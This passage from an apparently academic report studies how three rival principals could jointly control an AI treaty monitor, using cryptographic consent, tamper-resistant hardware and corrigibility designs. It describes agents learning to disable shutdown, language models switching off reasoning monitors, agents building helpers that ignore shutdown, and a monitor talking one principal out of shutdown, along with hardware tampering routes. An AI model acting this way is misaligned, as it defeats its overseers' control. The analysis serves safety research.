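The principals can also use *additive secret sharing* to split a secret so that only all of them together can recover it. Suppose A, B and C randomly pick 17, 88 and 37 as their shares. The shares add up to 142, and the secret is the last two digits, 42, which nobody knows until all three shares are added. If B and C add only theirs, they get 125, or 25 after dropping the first digit. They learn nothing about the secret from this, because each of the hundred possible shares that A might hold would give a different secret. Real systems use far larger numbers, so that nobody can guess the secret by trying every possibility.

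Porechna's design uses fresh shares for every approval and combines them with the hash of the particular change, so the result authorizes nothing else. If the check instead accepted anyone who supplied a fixed secret, whoever added up the shares for the first repair would know it and could approve the next change alone. Each principal also signs in the ordinary way, but a thief with all the signing keys and none of the shares would still fail. The principals do have to create a stock of shares in advance, store them safely and replace them as they run out. That seems worth the trouble for changes to the weights, which should be rare, but probably not for routine updates.

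### Encrypted weights give everyone an off switch

As a shortcut, A, B and C could encrypt the monitor's weights and use secret sharing to split the decryption key, so that none of them could use the weights without the other two. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a related scheme in which chips encrypt a model's weights before releasing them and only certain other chips can decrypt them. Encrypting the weights is a good defence against theft, and it would also make it harder for A to search a private copy of the monitor for blind spots.

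Encrypting the weights does not enforce the consent rule, though. When the monitor starts, its machine has to assemble the key, and anyone who can read the machine's memory at that moment can copy it. They can then encrypt altered weights with the same key, and the machine will load them the next time it starts. Signatures on the file's hash prevent this. Encryption also doesn't protect the monitor's written instructions, and altering those can change its behaviour just as much.

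Splitting the key also works badly for shutdown. A running machine has already decrypted its weights, so it keeps running even if all three principals withdraw their shares. If it has to restart after a power cut or for maintenance, it needs all three shares again, so A can keep it off by withholding one, and might even cause the power cut deliberately. Each principal therefore has a veto over running the monitor, although the aim was to prevent any one of them from stopping it.

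Several published designs also stop a machine when consent is missing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits on each chip, each of which disables essential logic unless it has recently received a licence. Stopping the machine makes sense when the goal is to prevent dangerous training, but a system meant to catch violators can't do so while it is stopped.

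Licences can still protect the monitor if the principals set the renewal threshold low enough. If renewal takes all three signatures, one refusal stops the monitor. If it takes two signatures, two principals must refuse, and if it takes only one, all three must refuse. In the off-switch design, each circuit generates a fresh random number and accepts only a licence made for that number, so A couldn't stockpile licences.

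The monitor still needs its decryption key after a power cut. The machines at the different sites could hold shares of the key and release them automatically to any machine that attests to running the approved version, so no principal would have to consent to a restart. But someone who broke open enough of these machines could recover the key and read the weights. They would still need three signatures to make the other sites accept a changed version.

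### Copies, sites and power

Cryptography can prevent A from altering the monitor, but if the only copy runs in A's data centre, A can stop it without anyone else's signature by cutting the power. Preventing one principal from shutting the monitor down therefore also requires running copies at sites that different principals control.

The number of sites the monitor needs depends on whether its copies have to agree. If each copy can work alone, two sites under different principals are enough, because one continues when the other goes offline. But sometimes the copies have to agree. Suppose C withdraws its signature from version 15 a minute before the three-day wait ends, and the news reaches B's site but not A's. B's copy stays on version 14 while A's installs version 15. The copies can settle such cases by majority, provided that a majority of the original sites remains after one is lost.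 With one site per principal, this takes three sites, since two remain if A's goes offline.

A's site might also send false messages, for example by telling B's copy that C has withdrawn and C's copy that C hasn't. Suppose up to *f* of the N sites may send false messages or none, and messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. The copies can't wait for more than N − *f* answers, because the other *f* may never come. Any two groups of N − *f* sites share at least N − 2*f* sites. The two groups could reach different decisions unless at least one shared site works correctly. To guarantee this, N − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, so N must be at least 3*f* + 1.

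| What one principal's sites might do | Sites needed if it hosts *f* of them | With *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go dark, while the other copies work independently | *f* + 1 | 2 |
| Go dark, while the other copies decide by majority | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Go dark or lie, with no limit on message delays | 3*f* + 1 | 4 |

Three principals can't meet the last condition by dividing the sites among themselves, because one of them will always host at least a third. They would need a fourth site that none of them controls, perhaps in a neutral country. If messages are signed and always arrive within a known time, three sites are enough even when one sends false messages. But A could try to delay messages beyond that time by interfering with the network, so the fourth site may be worth its cost.

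The count also holds only if the sites fail separately. If B and C both buy electricity from A, or all the sites use one cable that A controls, A can stop every copy at once. The chips may also share a weakness. Petrie and Aarne explain that chips with a feature called Secure Boot run only *firmware*, the low-level code that operates the hardware, that the manufacturer has signed. If every site uses chips from a manufacturer in A's territory, A's government might order the company to sign firmware that disables them all or bypasses the authorization check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, raises the similar objection that remote switches on AI chips would give whoever controls them political leverage that many states would reject. A, B and C could reduce the danger by buying chips from different manufacturers, although only a few companies make advanced ones.

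Extra copies also make a joint shutdown harder, because the order has to reach every site and A could block it at its own site. Expiring licences are a backup, since a copy that misses the order stops when its licence runs out. But if any one principal can renew, A could sign the shutdown order in public and then keep renewing the licence for the copy in its own building. If renewal takes two signatures, A can't do this alone. B and C can then also stop the monitor without A by refusing to renew, as they can under the 2-of-3 shutdown rule.

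### The FlexHEG design

The most detailed plan for hardware that could enforce such rules is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, based on a concept by Dalrymple. Petrie and colleagues describe a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a *guarantee processor*, a small separate computer between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can inspect and encrypt whatever passes through, check it against a set of rules, and block the chip for violations. Its design would be public so that governments could compare randomly chosen processors with the published plans.

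The rules can be updated, and the principals can choose who has to sign an update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system could require more signatures than adjusting one setting within an agreed range. To stop owners from ignoring updates, the guarantee processor could block any chip that hadn't installed one for, say, three months. Doing the same in the monitor would bring back the veto over running, unless A, B and C required fewer signatures to renew the existing rules than to change them.

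The enclosure has to protect the guarantee processor from anyone with tools and time. A fine mesh of conductors in its walls can detect drilling, because a break changes the mesh's electrical properties. The device can then erase its keys or destroy the chip, for example with a surge of voltage. The enclosure also has to let heat out, since a modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggested that a loss of power could trigger destruction, so that nobody could disable the sensors by disconnecting them. That would make sense for a chip that must never operate outside its rules, but in the monitor it would let A destroy the copy in its own data centre by draining the backup battery.

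Rival states may also disagree about who should make the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each build one to the same specification, and the device would lock down whenever the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then exploit a secret flaw in its own processor, but either could stop the device by making its processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne also consider using three processors from different manufacturers, which would vote to settle disagreements, though they warn that adding processors may make sabotage easier. A, B and C could each supply one processor. They could require all three processors to agree before new weights are installed, but only two to keep the monitor running.

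Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Physical protection looks like the hardest part. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though they can't estimate what it would cost per device. They also describe an attack on Secure Boot in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment it checks a signature. A chip without protection against this can then accept a false signature. If A could do this to the machine in its own building, it might not need stolen keys.

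Their proposed development programme would cost between $10 million and $100 million. They estimate that engineers could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras into a tamper-evident enclosure within one to three years. Building FlexHEG into the main AI chips would take longer. They estimate that such chips would displace older ones at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin work. A, B and C could start sooner, because they need protected hardware only for the monitor's own sites.

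### The rule-enforcement module in Governable AI

Unlike FlexHEG, which controls what a chip may compute, the design by Wang and colleagues controls what an AI system may do. It puts a *rule-enforcement module* between the AI and the equipment it operates. The AI sends every command to this module, which passes it on, replaces it with a safe alternative or does nothing. In a self-driving car, it could reduce a dangerously sharp turn to the largest angle that the rules permit at that speed. The module loads new rules only if they carry a valid signature, and Wang and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from M of N authorized people for extra security. A, B and C could set both M and N to three.

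They tested the module with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, by having it plan routes on grids with blocked squares. They used ten random maps of each size and ran each map ten times. Without the module, the model succeeded 90% of the time on three-by-three grids, 70% on five-by-five and 10% on seven-by-seven. With the module rejecting illegal moves and prompting the model for new ones, it succeeded every time. They also altered the module and its rule file, and the operating system blocked both from loading. Another program tried to reach the controls directly and failed.

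These tests support the basic mechanism, but A, B and C can learn little from them about joint consent. The signing test used a single key, and no reported experiment used signatures from several parties. Rejecting an illegal move on a small grid is also much easier than deciding whether new weights will make the monitor overlook a data centre.

Wang and colleagues offer a formal proof that an AI can't break the mechanism, even if it has unlimited intelligence and knows every detail of the design. The proof assumes that the cryptography holds, that people can write adequate safety rules, and that nobody attacks the hardware. Given those assumptions, it mainly shows that the module applies the rules the authorized signers signed. This could still be valuable against an AI that can only send commands, but it offers much less protection against A, which can physically tamper with the machine.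 The proof also covers only a single installation. Wang and colleagues leave distributed systems and detailed procedures for updating rules to future work, and the monitor needs both.

### What existed by 2026

Ansari's April 2026 review rates twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI. The one closest to this section's subject lets a training run start only after several parties have signed. Ansari reports that no prototype exists and gives it the lowest rating, "speculative". The open questions include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what happens when one doesn't respond. Ansari rates FlexHEG one step higher, as technically plausible but still in need of research and a working prototype.

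*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic about a related mechanism, in which chips run only workloads that a verifier has approved with a signature, and rates it as moderately feasible within two to five years. This may be partly because one verifier could give the approval, so there is no need to decide what happens when A doesn't answer.

The 2024 FlexHEG memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which could help identify what a chip is doing, but none that combines the enclosure, the guarantee processor and updates signed by several parties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that full governance built into chips is not yet available for most hardware, although existing hardware can help protect weights.

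Work on individual components is more advanced. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes independent laboratory tests of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design that Petrie and Aarne consider a possible basis for the guarantee processor. The tests included attempts to read secrets from the chip's physical emissions and to disrupt its calculations. Researchers have also built a sensor for protective meshes from less than €10 of parts, and it detected every probing and soldering attack in their tests.

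Ansari argues that hardware for verifying agreements only needs to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, not impossible. This is probably enough for most of the monitor's work. If inspectors from B and C find a broken seal in A's data centre, they know not to trust that copy of the monitor, and they still have their own. It is not enough for the keys inside the enclosure, because A could copy them in an afternoon, and B and C would learn from the broken seal only that they needed to replace the keys.

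## Giving the system a reason to accept joint instructions and refuse partial ones

The authorization check can stop people who lack the right signatures, but it is a weaker barrier against the monitor itself, which runs constantly on the same machines and may come to understand them better than the engineers do. A capable monitor might copy itself to a computer that the check doesn't cover, exploit a flaw in the code that counts signatures, or persuade C not to sign. A, B and C therefore need a monitor that has no reason to do any of these things.

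Soares and colleagues explain why adding barriers is a poor substitute. Suppose an agent would gain by deceiving its builders, so they add a penalty for deception to its goal. The agent then has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty doesn't cover. Even if it finds none, the builders are running a program that will harm them if it does. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

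A small experiment produced this kind of workaround. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) trained agents to reach a goal in a *gridworld*, a simulated map made of squares. The agents had to cross a square that usually triggered a shutdown order, but they could first make a detour to press a button that disabled the square. One version of the agent had no way to refuse the order, so it learned to prevent it. When that square was the only working shutdown square, this version pressed the button in 80% of 64 training runs and accepted shutdown in fewer than 2%.

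Several formal proposals try to remove the incentive itself. They assume a single overseer, so A, B and C would have to adapt them.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action that has value *U* to a person. It wants to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what *U* is. It can act at once, tell her its plan and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. The payoffs are:

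| Robot's move | If she would switch it off | If she would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Wait for her decision | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person lets the robot act if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative. Suppose the robot thinks *U* is +4 with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average, because the person will stop the robot in the bad case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

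The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the person's judgement. If the robot already knows *U*, it learns nothing by waiting, and any chance that she will decide wrongly is a reason to bypass her. An uncertain robot can tolerate some mistakes by her. If she decides wrongly with probability *e* in the example, waiting is worth 3(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, which is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 40%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

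Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that uncertainty doesn't help if the builders gave the agent the wrong rule for learning what people want. They imagine an agent built to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will try to find out, but it will still resist programmers who try to stop it from drugging people. A monitor that equated its principals' interests with the number of breaches it reported would have the same flaw.

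### Extending the game to three principals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a second human could complicate the problem, but leave this to future work. The following extension to three principals is this report's own derivation.

Let *U*<sub>A</sub>, *U*<sub>B</sub> and *U*<sub>C</sub> be the value to each principal of keeping the monitor on, with shutdown counted as zero. Suppose that the monitor maximises a weighted sum

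*W* = *w*<sub>A</sub>*U*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*U*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>C</sub>*U*<sub>C</sub>,

where no weight is negative and at least one is positive. If all three principals sincerely and correctly want the monitor off, all three values are negative. *W* is then negative whatever the weights are, so the monitor does better by shutting down. It doesn't even need to know how to compare A's losses with B's. The same argument works for any other change, if each *U* stands for the value of keeping the old version instead of the new one.

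When an instruction is partial, as when only A and B want the monitor off, *W* may be positive or negative, depending on the weights and on how much each principal would gain or lose. The following example gives every principal a weight of 1.

| State of the monitor | Probability | Value to A, B, C | *W* | Who orders shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works well | 80% | +4, +4, +4 | +12 | Nobody |
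| It has a fault that hurts everyone | 10% | −3, −1, −2 | −6 | A, B and C |
| It has a fault that C profits from | 10% | −10, −10, +1 | −19 | A and B |

If the monitor disables the check and carries on whatever happens, the average value of *W* is 0.8 × 12 − 0.1 × 6 − 0.1 × 19 = 7.1. If it leaves the check in place and obeys only joint instructions, the principals stop it in the second state and the average rises to 7.7. The monitor therefore has a reason to keep the check working. In general, this gain equals the losses that joint instructions prevent, so it can't be negative as long as those instructions are correct.

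In the third state, C profits from the fault and won't sign, so there is no joint instruction. But when the monitor sees signatures from A and B alone, it can infer that it is in this state, where *W* is −19, and it will switch itself off. C would need more than ten-elevenths of the total weight to prevent this. So a monitor that maximises a weighted sum has a reason to obey joint instructions, but it may also obey partial ones. A and B could exploit this by exaggerating their losses.

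Stopping may well be the better outcome here, since A and B together lose 20 and C gains only 1. Under a 2-of-3 rule for shutdown, A and B would have the right to order it. But maximising a weighted sum doesn't reliably enforce a 2-of-3 rule either. If the values were −1, −1 and +10, *W* would be +8, and the monitor would have a reason to resist an order that A and B were entitled to give. Only a unanimous order guarantees that *W* is negative, and the error rates for the different thresholds don't reflect this advantage of unanimity.

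The monitor could follow the unanimity rule exactly by basing its shutdown decision only on the largest of the three values, which is negative only when all three are. For a 2-of-3 rule, it could use the middle value. But maximising the largest value would be a bad way to do the rest of its work, because it would then accept any loss to A and B for a small gain to C.

The derivation also assumes that the principals are right. If a forged report convinces all three that a sound monitor is faulty, they will sign a joint instruction although *W* is positive, and a monitor that is confident it is sound will have a reason to resist. Unanimity helps because three independent signatures are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of thresholds, that each principal orders a needed shutdown with probability 0.9 and an unneeded one with probability 0.05. If wrong and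 missed shutdowns are equally bad, the monitor would have a reason to resist one principal's order only if it were more than 94.7% sure that it was sound, and an order from all three only if it were more than 99.98% sure. If a single forgery fooled all three principals on one occasion in a hundred, the threshold for a joint order would fall to about 98.6%.

### When the system knows things its principals don't

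Even perfectly rational principals may lack information that the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI can then do better by sometimes bypassing a person whose goals it fully shares.

In their main example, an AI helps someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has some code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of zero:

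| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for the human's decision, she should allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives them an average payoff of 1. Their average payoff rises to 7/4 if the AI runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. She then also knows that the AI has the newer code whenever it waits.

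Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always wait without any loss if the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, or if the AI can tell her everything it has observed. Giving her more information, but not all of it, can make the AI wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but when she sees the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. Letting the AI send more messages can have the same effect if the messages still can't convey everything.

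This is awkward for A, B and C, because their monitor has to keep each principal's secrets from the other two and reads far more logs than anyone could review before deciding whether to sign. A monitor whose only goal was to serve all three as well as possible might therefore sometimes have good reason to act without them.

A, B and C should probably forbid this anyway and accept the loss, like the drop from 7/4 to 1 in the example. Garber and colleagues assume that the AI has the right goal, but the principals want an off switch mainly because the goal may be wrong.

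*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two AI agents and one human. Each agent can choose between two actions or let the human choose for it. The game counts as corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both agents to let the human choose. In one case, the agents are unsure whether they are playing a game in which their interests might conflict. For some beliefs about this, an agent lets the human choose more often as the human becomes less reliable. The paper doesn't help with principals who disagree, but it could matter for copies of the monitor at different sites, because their choices may interact in ways that tests of a single copy would miss.

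### Utility indifference with joint consent as the trigger

*Utility indifference* is meant to make an agent expect equal value whether or not its overseers shut it down. Soares and colleagues begin with two scores, *U*<sub>N</sub> for normal work and *U*<sub>S</sub> for shutting down properly. If the agent switches from one score to the other when someone presses the shutdown button, it has a reason to cause or prevent the press, depending on which case it expects to score higher. They add a correction term, *f*, to remove the difference between the expected scores.

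For A, B and C, the trigger would be their joint consent instead of a button. The monitor's score would then be:

- *U*<sub>N</sub> if at least one consent is missing
- *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f* if all three have consented

where

*f* = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | consent incomplete] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | all have consented].

E is the expected value given the monitor's latest action. If the monitor expects 100 points from normal work and 20 from shutdown, then *f* is 80 and the monitor expects 100 points either way, so it wouldn't give up even one point of normal work to stop the third principal from signing. Once all three have signed, *f* is fixed, and the monitor can only improve its score by shutting down well.

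Soares and colleagues show that this formula fails in two ways, and both failures carry over to three principals.

The monitor has no incentive to ensure that anything it creates will also shut down. Suppose it can write a helper program that ignores shutdown orders, saving enough effort to raise the value of normal work from 100 to 101. The helper makes a shutdown disastrous, so *U*<sub>S</sub> falls from 20 to −500. The correction term rises to 601 to offset this, so the monitor's expected score is 101 whether or not it is shut down. It will therefore write the helper to gain one point, however much damage the helper would do after a shutdown. This breaks the condition that A, B and C must control everything the monitor builds.

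The agent also has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score when the button is unpressed is 10. The correction term gives it the same 10 after a press, so it builds the arm. A monitor couldn't press a button that requires three signatures, but it might do something alarming whenever its results were disappointing, so that all three principals would shut it down.

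Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the incentive to manage the news. They think the indifference to successors will be harder to fix, because it follows from the balancing itself. They add that *U*<sub>S</sub> is difficult to define. For example, the builders would have to decide whether the monitor should stop recording immediately or first seal the evidence it had collected.

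With three principals, an order from A alone doesn't trigger the correction term, so the monitor goes on maximising *U*<sub>N</sub>. If A starts to cut the power, preventing this will usually make *U*<sub>N</sub> higher. The formula makes the monitor neutral about joint shutdown but leaves it with the usual incentive to protect itself from any principal acting alone.

### Nayebi's ranked goals

Unlike utility indifference, which balances two scores, Nayebi ranks five goals:

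1. Wait for the human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the assigned job.

The agent adds up its scores on these goals, with weights α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>5</sub> that get smaller down the list. It scores +1 on the first goal if it waits and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off, so not waiting loses it 2α<sub>1</sub>. Nayebi sets α<sub>1</sub> high enough that no gain on the lower goals can make up for this loss. In the file-deletion example, the agent would always wait and settle for an average payoff of 1.

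Nayebi proves that, in a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and then to do the job as well as these goals allow. This holds even if the human makes mistakes. The proof assumes that the agent maximises these scores and that they measure the right things. Both assumptions are difficult to meet, and Nayebi lists accurately measuring honesty and side effects over long tasks as an open problem.

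Another theorem covers many rounds, small errors in the scores, and agents that create other agents with the same five goals, but its assumptions are restrictive. Let γ be the value the agent gives to a reward in the next round, relative to the same reward now. The theorem requires a safety margin for the fourth goal that is greater than 2*S*γ/(1 − γ), where *S* is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible score for the job. The margin is always smaller than α<sub>4</sub>, and *S* is greater than 4α<sub>4</sub> because the first three weights are each larger than α<sub>4</sub>. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means that γ must be less than 1/9. As stated, the theorem covers only agents that hardly care about the future, and a system that monitors a treaty for years should probably care more than that.

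Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. So if A had tampered with a copy of the monitor, B couldn't rely on a general test to tell whether the copy was safe, and would do better to check whether it still matched the approved version.

A, B and C would have to change at least the first three goals to adapt the design. The monitor should wait for a joint decision, and the off switch should work only when all three use it together. The honesty goal would also have to cover selective disclosure, since an AI that says only true things can still choose which ones to disclose.

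Nayebi's proof that the human benefits also assumes a *vigilant* overseer, who always switches the agent off when its action is expected to do more harm than stopping. Three principals bound by unanimity may not be vigilant as a group. When the values are −10, −10 and +1, the group loses 19, but C keeps the monitor on. The ranked goals could still make the monitor obey joint instructions, but they wouldn't guarantee that it was good for the principals as a group.

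### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method changes an existing goal so that the agent accepts updates. Hudson's paper, *Corrigibility Transformation*, appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The transformation has four parts:

1. The builders let the agent refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing one.
2. They score each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates, whether or not it actually refuses.
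3. They add a small bonus for accepting updates.
4. They train the agent to care only about the score for its current action, which it receives after choosing the action but before carrying it out.

Suppose that walking straight to the goal is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down, while a detour to disable the shutdown square is worth 8. If accepting shutdown earns the agent the 10 it would have got by refusing, plus a bonus of 1, then walking straight and accepting shutdown scores 11, more than any other option. The agent therefore takes the route it would take if nobody could shut it down, but still accepts shutdown.

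Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. Until the first update request, the agent performs as well as it would with the original goal, assuming that an action has the same results whatever the agent's goal is. A further version makes the agent avoid creating agents that resist updates, but it requires a list of the actions that would create them, and nobody has a complete one. Hudson also warns that the method doesn't discourage ways of preventing updates that don't set back the agent's goal at all, so the agent's builders have to make sure that interference sets it back at least slightly.

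One of Hudson's experiments comes close to testing the distinction between joint and partial instructions. The gridworld had two shutdown squares, only one of which the builders had designated as a legitimate channel. The agent was supposed to disable the undesignated square but accept shutdown from the designated one. With both squares active, agents trained with the transformation accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of 64 runs. This is about as high as possible, because the square sent an order only 90% of the time. None of the four alternative training methods reached 10%.

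In another experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to their goal. Agents that could not refuse the update learned to avoid that fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised pieces, compared with 7.82 for agents with standard training, which could refuse. The agents that could not refuse still picked unsupervised unripe fruit. A monitor that learned a similar habit would behave well only where its principals were watching.

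Hudson also tested three language models on 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a second model would read their reasoning and stop their code if it noticed. When the models could switch off this oversight, they did so in 73% of cases. With a prompt based on the transformation, the figure fell to 1%, and attempts to hide their reasoning almost disappeared. But the new prompt explicitly told the models not to disable the oversight, so the result may only show that they followed instructions. Hudson expects that training the goal into a model would make it more robust, but the experiment didn't test this.

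A, B and C could designate only orders with three valid signatures as legitimate updates. This would give the monitor a reason to accept joint instructions, but the transformation wouldn't make it tolerate orders from A alone. In the gridworld, the correct behaviour was for the agent to go out of its way to disable the undesignated square. A monitor that did the equivalent might disable the power switch in A's data centre.

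### Unconcerned about shutdown, or seeking it

Thornley proposed a different approach in 2025, based on *incomplete preferences*. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor considers them equal in value. In Hudson's account, Thornley's agent has preferences only between possible futures of the same length. It may prefer one way of working until Friday to another, but it has no preference between stopping on Tuesday and stopping on Friday, so it won't give anything up to avoid an earlier shutdown. Hudson objects that such an agent may do its job less well, and that it may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as a certainty. These objections should be checked independently because Hudson is defending a competing method.

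This appeals to A, B and C because the monitor wouldn't resist any of them. But an order from A alone shortens the monitor's future just as a joint order does, so it would have no more reason to refuse one than the other, and only the authorization check would keep it from obeying A alone.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer explores a stranger idea, which others had raised before, of making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second-best option. The agent works inside two nested *sandboxes*, or restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would also let the agent escape from it and reach an off switch. For example, if the builders worry about the agent gaining unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a website that shuts it down when it visits. An agent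 too weak to escape does useful work instead.

Conitzer presents this as an idea to develop and discusses many ways it could fail. The agent might cause great damage to make sure it stayed off, or build other AI systems to help it. Training might not give it the intended goal. Its owners might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the agent, until it could do something dangerous without escaping.

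Shutdown would be a poor main goal for the monitor, because A could stop the monitor just by offering it an off switch. If the goal were shutdown by joint consent, the monitor would have a reason to alarm all three principals until they signed.

A, B and C could still use the idea as a backup if forging a joint approval immediately shut down the copy that forged it. A monitor that became able to defeat the authorization check would then turn itself off instead of using this ability for something else. A might help the copy in its own data centre escape, but the copies at the other sites would keep running.

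### How far refusal should go

Under the group version of corrigibility, the monitor declines an order from A alone and reports it, but doesn't act against A. If it only declined, A could keep trying in secret until something worked. Reporting prevents this secrecy and lets B and C respond with inspections or sanctions. But if the monitor chose which orders to report, or how to describe them, it could use its reports to influence who would later consent to its shutdown. It should therefore automatically report every order it declines to everyone, including A, at the same time and in the same words.

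Acting against A might prevent some tampering that the check can't, but the monitor may misunderstand what it sees. A's engineers might cut the power because the building is on fire, or a damaged cable might make a joint order appear to lack C's signature. If the monitor only declines and reports, such a mistake will do limited harm, because the principals can still cut the power at every site or let its licences expire. B and C are also better placed to confront A, since they can investigate, negotiate and change their minds.

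Even teaching a system to decline and report may be risky. A system trained to reject some corrections might learn to judge every correction for itself, and then start rejecting joint instructions too. Conitzer warns that training can produce a system that seems to pursue the right objective in every evaluation but behaves differently elsewhere.

Hudson's gridworld gives some evidence against the objection, because the agents learned to disable one shutdown channel while accepting the other. But the agents were small networks, and the difference between the channels was always visible to them. Hudson's language models received instructions about oversight but were not trained on which corrections to reject. Neither experiment tests whether a large model that has learned to refuse instructions with two signatures will still accept those with three.

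A, B and C can reduce the risk by separating misuse from correction. If A asks the monitor to leave a data centre out of its report, the monitor should refuse, because A is asking it to do its job dishonestly. This needn't teach it to resist correction, just as an accountant can refuse to falsify the books and still accept being replaced. If A instead tries to shut the monitor down or change its weights, it can let the authorization check block the order. It would tell A that the order needs two more signatures, report the attempt, and do nothing else. When the principals train it to distinguish partial from joint orders, they can use pairs of examples that differ only in whether a signature is missing, so that it is less likely to learn that some corrections are bad in themselves.

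The check can block an order from A alone that the monitor wrongly accepts, but it can't make the monitor cooperate with a joint order that it wrongly resists. So when the monitor is unsure whether a shutdown order is genuine, it should lean towards accepting it and leave the check to block it if it isn't. The disadvantage is that if A breaks the check in its own data centre, the monitor will let A stop that copy, and B and C will have to rely on the other copies.

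## How needing unanimity changes the incentive to avoid shutdown

If training leaves the monitor with a preference for staying on, under a unanimous rule it needs only one principal to refuse to shut it down. It might get that refusal just by talking, without having to defeat the authorization check.

### Winning over one principal

Suppose that A, B and C are all about to sign a shutdown order, and that the monitor can talk each of them out of it with probability *s*, independently of the others. With *n* principals, everybody still signs with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the monitor survives with probability

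1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *s* is 0.1, the monitor survives 10% of the time with one principal, 27% with three and 41% with five. A lower threshold makes survival harder, because more principals have to refuse:

| Chance of swaying each principal | Survival if any one of three can shut it down | Survival if two of three must agree | Survival if all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 0.7% | 14% |
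| 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 22% | 66% |

Unanimity does help the principals when the monitor wants a change, such as wider access to their data centres, because the monitor must then persuade all three. If *s*, its chance of persuading each one, is 0.1, it succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

The formula assumes that the principals decide independently. If every argument convinces either all of them or none, the monitor survives 10% of the time, regardless of the number of principals. If any argument that convinces one of three principals puts off the other two, it survives 30% of the time. Rivals are probably closer to the 30% case than allies would be, because a warning that B is about to cheat, for example, might persuade A but anger B.

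The monitor can also treat the principals differently. If it has a 28% chance with A and a 1% chance with each of the others, the average is still 10%, but the monitor can get nearly all of the benefit by working on A alone.

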